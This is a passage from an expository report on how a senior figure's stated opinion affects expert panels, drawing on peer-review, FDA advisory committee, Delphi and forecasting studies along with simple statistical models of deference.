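In both models, members give their opinions one at a time, after hearing the earlier speakers. Members of a Delphi panel give their first ratings simultaneously, which should remove much of the first speaker's advantage. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar arrangement at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers submitted scores privately and then discussed the papers online.

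The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed near the borderline and whose reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half the papers, chosen at random, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. They later invited the reviewer at the other extreme to join, so that the same people would take part either way and only the order would differ.

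The reviewers who opened the discussion had given average scores of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6. If opening a discussion brings extra influence, the conference should have accepted more papers in the first group. It accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower in the first group to 1 point higher.

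Some reviewers ignored the request to open the discussion, and others opened without being asked. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Even after a rough correction for this, having the most favourable reviewer open instead of the least favourable could give an advantage of only about two percentage points. The openers themselves moved toward their colleagues, with favourable ones lowering their scores by 0.10 on average and unfavourable ones raising theirs by 0.20.

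This is good evidence that speaking order alone matters little once specialists have formed and recorded their own opinions. It doesn't show whether having a senior person speak first would matter, because the researchers chose first speakers by their scores and did not compare professors with students. Reviewers could also read one another's reviews before the discussion, so the first speaker rarely revealed anything new.

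In older experiments, the first person to propose a solution had extra influence. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, McGuire and others reported in 1987 that the first proposal predicted a group's decision better than the opinions its members had given beforehand. But the members chose who went first, and people who volunteer may be more assertive or energetic throughout the discussion, which could also explain their influence. In 1991, Dubrovsky and others found that the first proposal and its proposer's status jointly affected the decision, but the first speakers had again volunteered. Weisband's 1992 experiment is less open to this objection because it was partly randomised. In it, people could influence the group by making the first concrete proposal after a general discussion.

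### From voting in turn to voting at once

The longest record of experts voting in different orders comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines and medical devices can be sold. In difficult cases, it consults committees of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public for a day and hold advisory votes on questions such as whether a drug is safe. Members do not work for the agency, so these votes show how experts respond to colleagues' opinions, not to a boss's.

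Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, describe how the drug committees used to vote sequentially. Each member gave their name and vote aloud, usually with reasons, then passed the microphone to the next, so the last member had heard everyone else. Of 38 such votes they collected, 17 were unanimous.

The agency changed the procedure after several years of controversy. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, and critics accused the FDA of failing to assess its risks. In February 2005, a committee narrowly voted in favour of Vioxx and a similar drug, Bextra. It then emerged that ten of its 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics suspected that the committees were often unanimous because members conformed, and that this conformity favoured the industry.

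From about the start of August 2007, members voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member then stated their vote for the record and explained it. The agency published a draft of the new rules that November and the final guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings*, in August 2008. It said it was concerned that earlier votes could sway later ones, "perhaps even subconsciously", and that comments made during the vote could change how the remaining members understood the question.

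*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, an article in *Management Science*, covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after it. After adjusting for differences in the products, the questions and the committees' membership, the researchers estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

The obvious explanation is that later voters copied earlier ones, perhaps in the informational cascades described above. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how often this happened, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions. In their statistical model, some members vote only on their own assessment, while others also consider the earlier votes. A "herd vote" is one that a member of the second type would have cast differently without seeing the earlier votes. Nobody can observe this directly,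 so the researchers simulated each member's vote with and without the earlier votes and counted the differences.

They estimated that about half of members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. The gap is unsurprising, since earlier votes often agree with what a member already thinks or are too evenly divided to change anyone's mind. On a typical committee of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question, which is enough to turn a 10–1 result into a unanimous one.

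Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% versus 38%). Newham and Midjord also estimated that regular members were better informed on average, so temporary members may have had good reason to listen to them. This is the closest their results come to a comparison by seniority, but it is a loose one, because a temporary member may be an eminent specialist whom the agency has invited for a single drug.

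The *Management Science* article offers another explanation. Members who know they will hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own have less reason to question them during the discussion. When everyone votes at once, members can't wait for those votes. To test this, the researchers measured the range of topics in each meeting. They used a computer to place words with similar meanings close together, then calculated how widely the words spoken were scattered. The range widened after 2007, which accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining effect of the voting change was not statistically significant.

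Other changes in the discussions are consistent with this. The share of questions directed to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal. Speakers also differed less in how much status and confidence their language conveyed. If those differences partly reflect real seniority, then voting simultaneously may reduce senior members' influence even before the vote. But the researchers used software to estimate status from word choice and did not compare the estimates with anyone's actual rank.

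Both explanations could account for the same evidence. Newham and Midjord's model relies partly on comparing sequential with simultaneous votes, so if discussions also improved when the procedure changed, some of what it counts as herding may be the result of poorer discussion before the change. The *Management Science* estimate may overstate the importance of discussion, because harder cases would produce both wider discussions and more split votes. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so there is no control group, and the agency was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Still, the results held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair.

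In *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), Urfalino and Costa raise a different problem: the reform also replaced spoken votes with silent ones. A member who votes aloud can say "yes, but only for severe cases", and the next member may then answer that narrower question. People who disagree about the original question can all say yes to a modified one. Some of the old unanimity may therefore have come from members changing the question rather than giving in.

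Recommendations also seem to have become safer. Of the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved, six of the 70 reviewed under sequential voting later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with five of the 145 reviewed under simultaneous voting. Those numbers are too small to rule out chance. The evidence is stronger for boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety label. Among drugs approved without one, 14 of the 43 reviewed under sequential voting later received one, compared with six of the 68 reviewed under simultaneous voting.

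### Late speakers in the minority

On one FDA advisory committee, members whose seats meant that they spoke later were significantly more likely to vote with the minority, the opposite of what we would expect if late speakers tended to conform. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* (Broniatowski and Magee, 2013) reports this result from meetings of the panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005.

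Speaking later was associated with being in the minority both in meetings with sequential voting and in those with simultaneous voting, which this panel sometimes used even before the reform. Voting order can't have been responsible when members voted simultaneously, so the cause there must be the order of discussion or who sat where. At sequential meetings, voting later was also associated with being in the minority, but more weakly than speaking later.

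The result contradicts the claim that people who speak late just go along with the others. It also doesn't look like a pure cascade, in which any disagreement comes at the start, before the copying begins. But early speakers could still have had a lot of influence. Suppose four of nine members privately favour a device and five oppose it, and the first three to speak are all in favour. They persuade two of the opponents, and the panel approves the device by 6 votes to 3. The three who voted against it all spoke late, but so did the two who changed their minds.

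Broniatowski and Magee included only votes with a minority, which left out any meeting where every late speaker conformed. Their study can therefore show who dissents when somebody does, but not how often everyone conforms. Different kinds of members may also have sat in different seats. If organisers tended to put visiting specialists or consumer representatives at the end of the table, those members might have dissented wherever they sat.

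Nothing in these results suggests that panels were seated by seniority, so we can't tell from them whether late speakers were resisting their superiors. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* reports that, among 536 members who served between 2011 and 2016, those who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority. Dissenters may talk more because they have more to explain. Whatever the reason, neither speaking late nor speaking at length reliably shows who is leading a panel.

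### Should junior members speak first?

Many institutions have tried to protect junior members by letting them go first. In the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases. Justices of the US Supreme Court speak from most to least senior but used to vote in the reverse order, reportedly to spare junior justices pressure from their elders. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) describes both customs and shows why putting juniors first can fail.

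In one model, group members want a reputation for being well informed, and everybody knows how reliable each member's information is. Members speak in turn, and each gives the answer that seems more likely to be right given their own information and what they have heard. This can start an informational cascade, in which members repeat earlier answers regardless of their own information.

In one example, a committee of four has to answer yes or no, and at first each answer is equally likely to be right. The members' information is right 62.5%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time, and they speak in order from least to most reliable. The first two say yes, which makes yes 75% likely to be right. Even if the third member's information points to no, yes is still 52% likely, so the third member says yes either way and the others ignore that answer. The fourth member's information points to no and outweighs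 that of the first two, so the committee decides on no.

This is a mistake if the third member's information pointed to yes, because the first three members together outweigh the fourth. The committee would have decided correctly if the third and fourth members had swapped places. After the most reliable member said no, yes would have been 37.5% likely to be correct, low enough for the third member's yes to be informative. That yes would have raised the chance to 62.5% and reversed the decision.

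A calculation from these figures shows that under the juniors-first order, the group always gives the answer its most reliable member would have given alone, even though everybody speaks. That answer is right 83.3% of the time. Swapping the last two speakers raises accuracy slightly, to 85.3%.

No single order works for every committee. If the best-informed member speaks early, the others may not dare to disagree. If several less-informed members speak first and agree, they can keep a better-informed one from disagreeing. With five or more members of nearly equal reliability, two early answers that agree can be enough to make everyone else repeat them. The thesis *Information aggregation and the order of speech* found that, in a model with two experts, it was generally better for the senior one to speak first, and better still to let the experts choose when to speak.

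Collecting all the answers at the same time avoids the problem when yes and no start out equally likely, because no member has heard anything that could override their own information. This supports the Delphi method's private first round. But it can fail when one answer is the clear favourite from the start. Suppose a proposal is 70% likely to be good, and two members have information that is right 65% and 75% of the time. If they report at the same time, the less accurate member will say "good" even if their information suggests "bad", because "good" is still more likely. If the more accurate member speaks first and says "bad", the chance that the proposal is good falls to 44%, and the less accurate member will then give whichever answer their own information supports.

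In these models, "senior" means better informed. An agency head may instead have more power than knowledge. The group would then gain little from hearing the head first, because the head's opinion would give the other members little information. They would still have a reason to repeat it.

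## When does a senior person's opinion arouse suspicion or split the panel?

Members who receive the agency head's message between rounds learn that the head would give the proposal an 8 and wanted them to know this before they finished rating. Some may not think about why the head told them, while others may wonder what the head stands to gain. The message could therefore raise some ratings and leave others unchanged or lower them.

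No published experiment appears to have asked expert panelists whether they suspected a superior of having a hidden agenda. The evidence comes from studies of consumers, doctors reading about invented drugs, journal reviewers and people judging imaginary teams.

### What a biased sender can still communicate

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing. The head's 8 is cheap talk. Paying for half the project out of the agency's travel budget would be stronger evidence of the head's opinion, because a head who thought the project was poor would be unlikely to do that. In an introduction to the subject, Farrell and Rabin suspected that people share most information without such costly actions.

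Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver but wants a different result. In their model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the message tells the receiver. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected part of the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

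Suppose the head knows exactly what rating the proposal deserves, and every value from 1 to 9 is equally likely. The members want to give that rating, but they know the head wants them to go one point higher. If they took the head's number literally, the head would add a point. If they subtracted a point to compensate, the head would add two. The members therefore can't trust an exact number, but they can believe the head who says only "weak" (below 3) or "strong" (above 3). They then give the middle of the range, which is 2 for "weak" and 6 for "strong". If the proposal deserves exactly 3, the head would like it to get a 4, which is equally far from 2 and 6, and so gains nothing by lying. The head prefers to say "strong" for any better proposal and "weak" for any worse one.

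In this example, an 8 from the head means only that the proposal deserves more than a 3, so a member who has already given it a 4 learns very little. The message could distinguish three ranges if the head wanted only half a point extra, but it could convey nothing if the head wanted two points or more.

Real members have to guess how biased the head is, and they may guess wrongly. But under the model, members should keep the ratings they had if a message conveys nothing, so this kind of suspicion gives them no reason to move away from the 8.

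### Advice from someone with a stake

People seem to discount advice when the adviser profits from it. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tested a model of this from *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024). In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about people who recommended a credit card, a house or a medicine. A stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended the credit card, and would earn a bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated whether the card was much better for them than other cards.

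The larger an adviser's bonus for recommending a card, the less people believed the recommendation, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. The researchers call this "explaining away". A large bonus is reason enough to recommend a card, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is good.

The same reasoning applies to the agency head. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and a disinterested head would endorse 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that the proposal is good from 50% to 80%. If the head has a stake and would endorse 95% of good proposals and 70% of bad ones, an endorsement raises that chance only to 58%.

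A second experiment, with 555 people, changed the scenarios so that the adviser and the participant gained together, for example by splitting the bonus. Larger incentives now made people trust the advice more. Suspicion therefore depends on what kind of stake the head has. The head has a reason to exaggerate a project's merits if they get credit once it is approved, but a reason to judge it carefully if they get credit only when it works.

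Each participant rated all 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, which made it obvious what the researchers were varying. The researchers also told participants exactly how much each adviser would earn. Panel members would usually have to infer that the head had a stake, and some might never think about it.

### What makes a message look like a tactic

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people use what they know about persuasion to cope with attempts to persuade them. People have beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, and whether those tactics work and are fair. They use these beliefs to judge both the product and the person selling it. A panel member who decides that the head's message is a tactic may therefore give the 8 less weight and also think less of the head.

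The model comes from research on consumers. Isaac and Calder (2025) note in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that it has since influenced many other fields, but none of the work described here applies it to panels that rate in rounds. The points below about the head's message are therefore inferences from the model, not findings.

Timing is probably the most obvious clue. A rating that the head sends with the original invitation could pass for background information. But if the head sees the first-round median of 5 and then writes that the proposal looks like an 8, the message seems like an attempt to change the result, especially if the panel is rating twenty proposals and the head comments on only one.

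A missing explanation can also arouse suspicion. Members would expect a head who had read a confidential report on the project to mention it. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues have modelled how a listener should judge what a speaker leaves out, given the speaker's possible agenda. In their example, a researcher funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. An 8 with no explanation could likewise mean that the head has no good argument, though the head may also have kept the message short to avoid influencing the panel too much.

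Members may also object that the organisers promised an independent process. They can object to the tactic on these grounds even if they think the head is sincere and well informed, and their objection is stronger if the panel's rules forbid anyone to signal a preferred result.

People don't always question a persuader's motives. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise work by Campbell and Kirmani in 2000, which found that people's inferences about those motives depend on how readily the motives come to mind and how much spare mental capacity people have. A panel member rating the last of forty proposals late at night may accept the head's rating of 8 without considering why the head gave it.

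### Specialists who know about a conflict of interest

Doctors say conflicts of interest matter, but it is less clear whether this belief affects their judgements. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 internists read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers varied the trials' quality and stated source of funding. When a drug company had funded a trial, the internists were less likely to consider it rigorous, trust its results or prescribe the drug, according to NEJM Clinician. But NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the internists knew the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. This may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

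*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014) describes a similar experiment with general practitioners. Telling them who had funded a trial, with or without the authors' financial conflicts, made no statistically significant difference to their confidence in its conclusions. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

In the largest test, John and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly varied whether people reviewing real submissions to the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* saw the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. Across nearly 1,500 papers over four years, the disclosures had no effect on any quality rating, even though the reviewers said that conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019)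 suggests that reviewers ignored the disclosures because nobody had told them how a conflict should affect their ratings.

Of these experiments, this one most resembles an expert panel, because specialists were making real assessments and did not have to guess whether a conflict existed. It suggests that a head's known stake might make little difference. However, a routine disclosure from an unfamiliar author is easier to overlook than an unexpected message from the agency's head.

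Members who become suspicious may still comply. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), report six experiments in which learning about an adviser's conflict of interest could lower people's trust in the advice but increase the pressure they felt to follow it. *Insinuation Anxiety* compares the disclosure to a request for a favour. Once an adviser has admitted to earning a bonus if you agree, refusing denies them that bonus.

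In four more experiments, three with medical scenarios and one with real money, Sah and colleagues (2018) found that people worried that rejecting the advice would suggest they distrusted the adviser. Similarly, if the head of a panel admits to having championed the proposal for years, a member who thinks the head is biased might rate it higher to avoid implying so, though anonymity should reduce this pressure.

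### Leaders who back a majority or a minority

A senior person's support may help a popular option and harm an unpopular one. Martin, Thomas and colleagues tested this in *When leaders are in the numerical majority or minority* (2018). Students at British universities read about a seven-person team choosing how to destroy a tumour with rays. High-intensity rays would also damage the healthy tissue around it, and low-intensity rays were too weak. One solution was to cut through the tissue and use high-intensity rays. Participants were told that either five or two members favoured this solution, and whether the leader did. They then rated it from 1 to 9.

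The first experiment had 102 participants. When most of the team favoured the solution, the average rating was 6.80 if the leader supported it too and 5.24 if the leader did not. When only two members favoured it, the average rating was lower with the leader's support (4.71) than without it (6.33). Averaged over all conditions, the leader's support had no reliable effect, because the increase and the decrease largely cancelled out.

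The second experiment, with 56 postgraduates, confirmed only half of this pattern. Participants again rated the majority's solution higher when the leader supported it (7.07 compared with 5.28), but the leader's support made almost no difference to their rating of the minority's solution (6.00 compared with 5.93). They then read about a better solution that nobody in the team had proposed, aiming weak rays at the tumour from several directions. On average, they rated this 7.64 if the leader had sided with the minority and 5.64 if the leader had sided with the majority.

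Martin and colleagues think that people normally use two shortcuts, following the majority and following the leader. When both favor the same solution, people accept it without much thought, but when they conflict, people consider the problem more carefully. The ratings of the better solution fit this explanation. Participants might also have wondered why a leader would back an option that most of the team had rejected, but the researchers did not ask about the leader's motives.

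These results are only indirect evidence about panels. The participants weren't specialists, the leader had no power over them, and they rated each solution only once. Each condition had only 14 or 17 people. The researchers also compared a leader who supported the solution with one who did not, rather than one who said nothing, so part of the 1.56-point gap in the first experiment may have come from participants lowering their ratings because the leader did not support the solution.

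If the same thing happens in expert panels, the effect of the head's message depends on the first-round ratings. In the hypothetical panel of nine, only one member gave an 8, so the head would side with a minority. If most members had given a 7 or an 8, the head would side with the majority, and the few sceptics would probably be more inclined to give in.

### Agreement that follows a popular speaker

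People can also become suspicious of agreement that follows a senior person's opinion. Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, asked people online about an imaginary five-person team choosing between a blue and a yellow model aeroplane. Four members privately preferred blue. The fifth preferred yellow and voted first, aloud. Some participants read that the first voter was "very popular", and the others read nothing about that person's status.

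When the first speaker was popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one other member to switch their vote to yellow, compared with 46 of 120 when they knew nothing about the speaker. But about three-quarters of participants in both groups expected the other four to still privately prefer blue.

In the second experiment, participants didn't know what the members privately preferred. They saw that all five had voted for yellow, then rated which aeroplane was better on a 20-point scale. The average rating was 3.7 points past the midpoint toward yellow when the first speaker's status was unknown, and 2.4 points past it when the first speaker was popular. Participants still treated the unanimous vote as evidence when the first speaker was popular, but as weaker evidence than when the speaker's status was unknown.

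In a third experiment, the lone supporter of yellow spoke last. Most participants expected the other four to vote for blue whether or not this person was popular, and the person's popularity no longer affected participants' trust in the team's decision.

Popularity differs from rank, and the participants were predicting what imaginary people would do. Still, if ordinary observers discount agreement that follows a popular person's vote, panel members may well discount agreement that follows their agency head's message. If the next round's feedback shows that the median rose from 5 to 6 after the message, some members may treat the new median as a repeat of the head's opinion. This would keep them from counting the head's opinion twice, but it could also lead them to dismiss colleagues who had changed their minds for good reasons.

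### Feedback that seems to push people away

Feedback can apparently turn members against the panel's view even without a senior person. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, analysed five Delphi studies in which 628 psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses and other mental health workers judged which aspects of patients' lives were relevant to treating schizophrenia. Between the second and third rounds, the participants saw their own answers and the percentage of the panel who had called each item relevant.

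When the percentage of panelists who agreed was 75% or higher, it tended to rise in the next round, and when it was lower, it tended to fall. Barrios and colleagues concluded that people move toward the group's opinion when agreement is strong and away from it when agreement is below 75%.

The figures make the second half of that conclusion less surprising. For items that fewer than 75% of raters had called relevant, an average of 13.7% of ratings changed to match what the researchers call the group's opinion and only 6.2% changed to oppose it. This seems to contradict their conclusion. The figures are consistent only if the researchers counted the group's opinion on all these items as "not relevant". On that reading, roughly 26% of the "relevant" ratings for these items became "not relevant", while about 13% changed in the other direction.

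An expert who drops an item with 70% support moves away from the majority, but one who drops an item with 40% support moves toward it, even though this lowers what the paper calls agreement. The experts also had instructions to keep the final list as short as possible, which gave them good reason to drop items with middling support. No comparison group answered again without feedback, so some experts might have dropped these items anyway.

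The studies are still useful because they cover more than 100,000 ratings by real specialists. They show that members don't always follow a majority, particularly when the instructions give them a reason not to. Strongly supported items gained support and weaker ones lost it, which widened the gap between items, but the studies don't show panel members splitting into camps.

### A split that leaves the mean unchanged

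Suppose twelve members all rate a proposal 5 in the first round, and the head then sends them a rating of 8. Six trust the head and raise their ratings to 7, while six resent the message and lower theirs to 3. Every rating has changed, but the mean and median are still 5. The table compares this panel with two others that also began with twelve ratings of 5.

| Second round | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Average weight on the head's 8 | Same, with negative weights counted as 0 |
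|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half follow, half move away | six 7s, six 3s | 5 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Half follow, half ignore the message | six 7s, six 5s | 6 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Everyone follows a little | twelve 6s | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As with the nine-person panel, an organiser needs both the mean and the spread. Counting negative weights as 0 makes all three panels look alike, and the mean alone isn't enough to tell the second from the third. A control panel that also began with twelve 5s would probably show some spread, but much less than the first panel did.

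Group polarisation, in which a whole group becomes more extreme, would look different from a split panel. If twelve members started at 6, discussed the proposal and all finished at 7 or 8, the mean would rise and their ratings could stay close together. A panel that starts at 5, the midpoint of the scale, has no initial leaning for discussion to strengthen.

### Would differences in trust cause the split?

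Differences in members' trust in the head seem an obvious cause of a split. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests that political partisans can move apart after hearing the same statement because they disagree about the speaker's motives, but its experiments did not test this.

Distrust more easily explains why members would ignore the head than why they would do the opposite of what the head wants. Suppose again that a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the head endorses it. Members who think the head endorses 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones should now think it is 80% likely to be good. Members who think the head would endorse it regardless of quality, because it comes from a favourite colleague, should stay at 50%. These two groups would produce the second panel in the table, in which half follow the message and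 half ignore it.

A member will move in the opposite direction only if they see the message itself as a bad sign. They might believe that good proposals succeed without help and that the head intervenes mainly to rescue weak ones. If the head sends such messages about 60% of bad proposals and 30% of good ones, receiving one lowers the chance that the proposal is good from 50% to 33%. The timing of the message and a lack of stated reasons could encourage this belief.

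A member could also lower a rating without thinking any less of the proposal. Someone who expects half the panel to go up by two points may go down by two to offset the head's influence on the mean. Others may want to punish the head for interfering. Asking separately about the project's chance of success would help detect these motives too. If those answers stay the same while the funding ratings fall, the members are probably objecting to the message.

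So far, there is little evidence that many people move away from an opinion they are given. Few of the students in Lyon moved away from their manager's opinion, and almost none of the medical grant reviewers moved away from the invented scores. Participants in both experiments had little reason to suspect a hidden agenda, so an agency head's message might provoke more opposition. Still, a panel in which half the members follow the head and half ignore the message seems much more likely than one that divides into two opposed camps.

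An ambiguous message may divide people more than a blatantly manipulative one. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared how consumers focused on avoiding losses and consumers focused on making gains responded to advertising. The two groups judged a brand similarly when the advertiser's intent to manipulate was very obvious or not noticeable. They differed when it was somewhere in between, because the loss-focused consumers were quicker to suspect it. When the researchers prompted everyone to be suspicious, the gain-focused consumers reacted much as the loss-focused ones did. If panel members behave similarly, an unexplained score of 8 from the head might divide them more than an open demand for approval.

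## Does deference make the panel's judgement more or less accurate?

A member who defers to a better-informed agency head will usually give a more accurate rating. The panel's average may still get worse, because every member who defers copies the same opinion, including its errors. Whether the average improves depends on how accurate the head is, how many members the panel has, and how much they already make the same mistakes.

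### What happens to the average

Suppose the proposal has a correct rating, which will be known once its results are in. Each of *n* members rates it with an error. These errors are unbiased (they average zero in the long run) and independent (one member's error is unrelated to another's), with variance, or average squared size, *s*². The head's opinion has an independent random error with variance *t*², plus a bias *b*, the amount by which the head overrates such proposals on average.

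Before anyone hears from the head, members who rate too high partly cancel out members who rate too low. The expected squared error of the panel's mean is therefore only *s*²/*n*. If every member then gives the head's opinion a weight of *w*, the new mean is (1 − *w*) times the old mean plus *w* times the head's opinion, and its error mixes the two errors in the same proportions. Because those errors are unrelated, their product averages zero, which leaves:

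expected squared error = (1 − *w*)² × *s*²/*n* + *w*² × (*t*² + *b*²)

Adding members shrinks the first term but not the second, because they all take on the same error from the head.

The table applies this to twelve members whose ratings are typically off by 2 points and a head who is typically off by 1. The head is unbiased except in the fourth column.

| Weight on the head's opinion | Squared error of one member | Squared error of the panel mean | Panel mean, if the head overrates by 1 point | Panel mean, if members' errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
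|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.29 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With the error sizes from the earlier example, a member's own rating is most accurate when they give the head's opinion a weight of 0.8, which cuts their squared error from 4 to 0.8. But if all twelve members do this, the panel mean's squared error roughly doubles, from 0.33 to 0.65. The panel mean is most accurate when each member gives the head's opinion a weight of only 0.25, which reduces the mean's squared error from 0.33 to 0.25.

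The two weights differ because a single member's rating is less accurate than the head's opinion, while the average of all twelve members' ratings is more accurate, with only a third of the head's error variance. A member who compares the head's opinion only with their own rating ignores the other eleven. If the feedback included the first-round mean, each member's most accurate rating would be three-quarters of the way from the head's opinion to that mean. If every member gave that rating, the panel would reach the best possible error of 0.25, so the same rating would be best for the individual and the panel. The medical grant reviewers, though, gave their colleagues' supposed scores much less weight than was warranted.

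Deference makes this panel's average more accurate as long as members give the authority's opinion a weight below 0.5. In advice experiments, people give advice an average weight of about 0.3, which would be almost ideal here, with a squared error of 0.25. Reluctance to take advice makes individual members less accurate, but in this panel it keeps the average from moving too far toward the authority's opinion.

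That result requires a head who is more accurate than the members. If the head is only as accurate as a typical member, the best weight is about 0.08, and any weight above 0.15 does harm. A weight of 0.3 would then raise the panel's squared error to 0.52. The fourth column shows that the head's bias also matters. If it is large enough, almost any deference does harm, much as falsified feedback pulled panels away from the truth. The formula applies regardless of why members defer, but members who defer out of fear have no reason to give an inaccurate head less weight.

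Deference can also make a worse judgement look more certain. When every member gives the head a weight of 0.8, the typical spread of their ratings falls from 2 points to 0.4 while the panel's squared error doubles.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, separates what experts believe from what they assert in their role as experts. A doctor giving a second opinion may trust the first doctor's diagnosis, but the patient wants to know what the symptoms and test results suggest on their own. Similarly, a panel member could privately believe the proposal deserves a 7 because the head likes it, and still report the 4 that their own reading supports. Dellsén argues that agreement among experts who report their own assessments is a more reliable guide to the truth, other things being equal. Members can still learn from each other under this approach, because a member who changes a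 rating after checking the head's evidence is still making their own judgement.

*Value of independence between experts* rejects Dellsén's argument about reliability but argues that independence is still valuable because it helps a group use its full range of viewpoints. This dispute doesn't affect the result for the twelve-member panel, which follows from the assumptions about members' errors, but those assumptions may be wrong.

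### When members make the same mistakes

Specialists often have the same training, read the same studies and rely on the same application form. Their errors are then correlated, and averaging removes less of them. If the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*, the squared error of the panel's mean before anyone defers is:

*s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

However many members join, this can't fall below *r* times *s*². With a correlation of 0.5, the panel starts with a squared error of 2.17 (last column of the table). A weight of 0.8 on the head's opinion cuts that to 0.73, so deference that was harmful before now makes the panel much more accurate.

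A correlation of only about 0.09 between members makes the average of all twelve no more accurate than the average of six independent members. At that correlation, a weight of 0.8 neither helps nor harms accuracy, and at any higher correlation it helps. The claim that sensible deference makes a panel less accurate therefore depends on members being nearly independent, and in real panels they may not be.

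Deference also helps the panel more when the head doesn't share the members' mistakes, even if the head is no more accurate overall. Suppose a misleading pilot study gives all twelve members the same error, with a variance of 0.5. Each member's total error variance is 4, and the head's is 1. If the head hasn't seen the study, giving the head's opinion a weight of 0.8 reduces the panel's squared error from 0.79 to 0.67. If the study misled the head too, the same weight raises the panel's squared error to 0.83.

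### Forecasters who could see one another

Company earnings forecasts are a good test of this reasoning because companies publish the actual figures within weeks. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied Estimize, a website where analysts, other professionals and students predict companies' quarterly earnings per share. Before entering a forecast, users could open a page showing the current average and other people's forecasts, and the site recorded whether they opened it.

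Users who looked made more accurate forecasts, but their average was less accurate. Da and Huang divided the forecasts for each company and quarter into those by users who had looked and those by users who had not. The average of those who had not looked was the more accurate one in 59% of about 2,100 comparisons. A simple identity explains how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

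Without deference, the twelve panel members have an average squared error of 4 and a variance of about 3.67, so the squared error of their mean rating is 0.33. When they give the authority's opinion a weight of 0.8, their average squared error falls to 0.8, but their variance falls to 0.15, so the squared error of the mean rises to 0.65. The members are more accurate on average, but the panel is less accurate because their errors cancel out less.

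Users chose whether to look, and those who did may have known less to begin with. Da and Huang therefore worked with the site to hide the information from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast. The site then showed it to them and let them revise. Of the 13 companies in the pilot, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. This resembles comparing the first and second rounds of a Delphi exercise, though 13 companies is a small sample. Estimize soon made all its forecasts blind. According to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), Estimize's average beat the Wall Street consensus 64% of the time when users couldn't see one another's estimates, compared with nearly 57% when they could.

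Estimize users had no formal authority over one another, but some had more influence than others. Da and Huang identified these influential users mainly by how often other users looked at their forecasts. When they forecast above or below the current average, the final average moved in the same direction, yet these users were no more accurate than anyone else. When they were optimistic about a company whose share price was falling, the final average tended to be less accurate. Their errors were therefore especially harmful to the average's accuracy, as the formula predicts for a senior person whose influence exceeds their accuracy.

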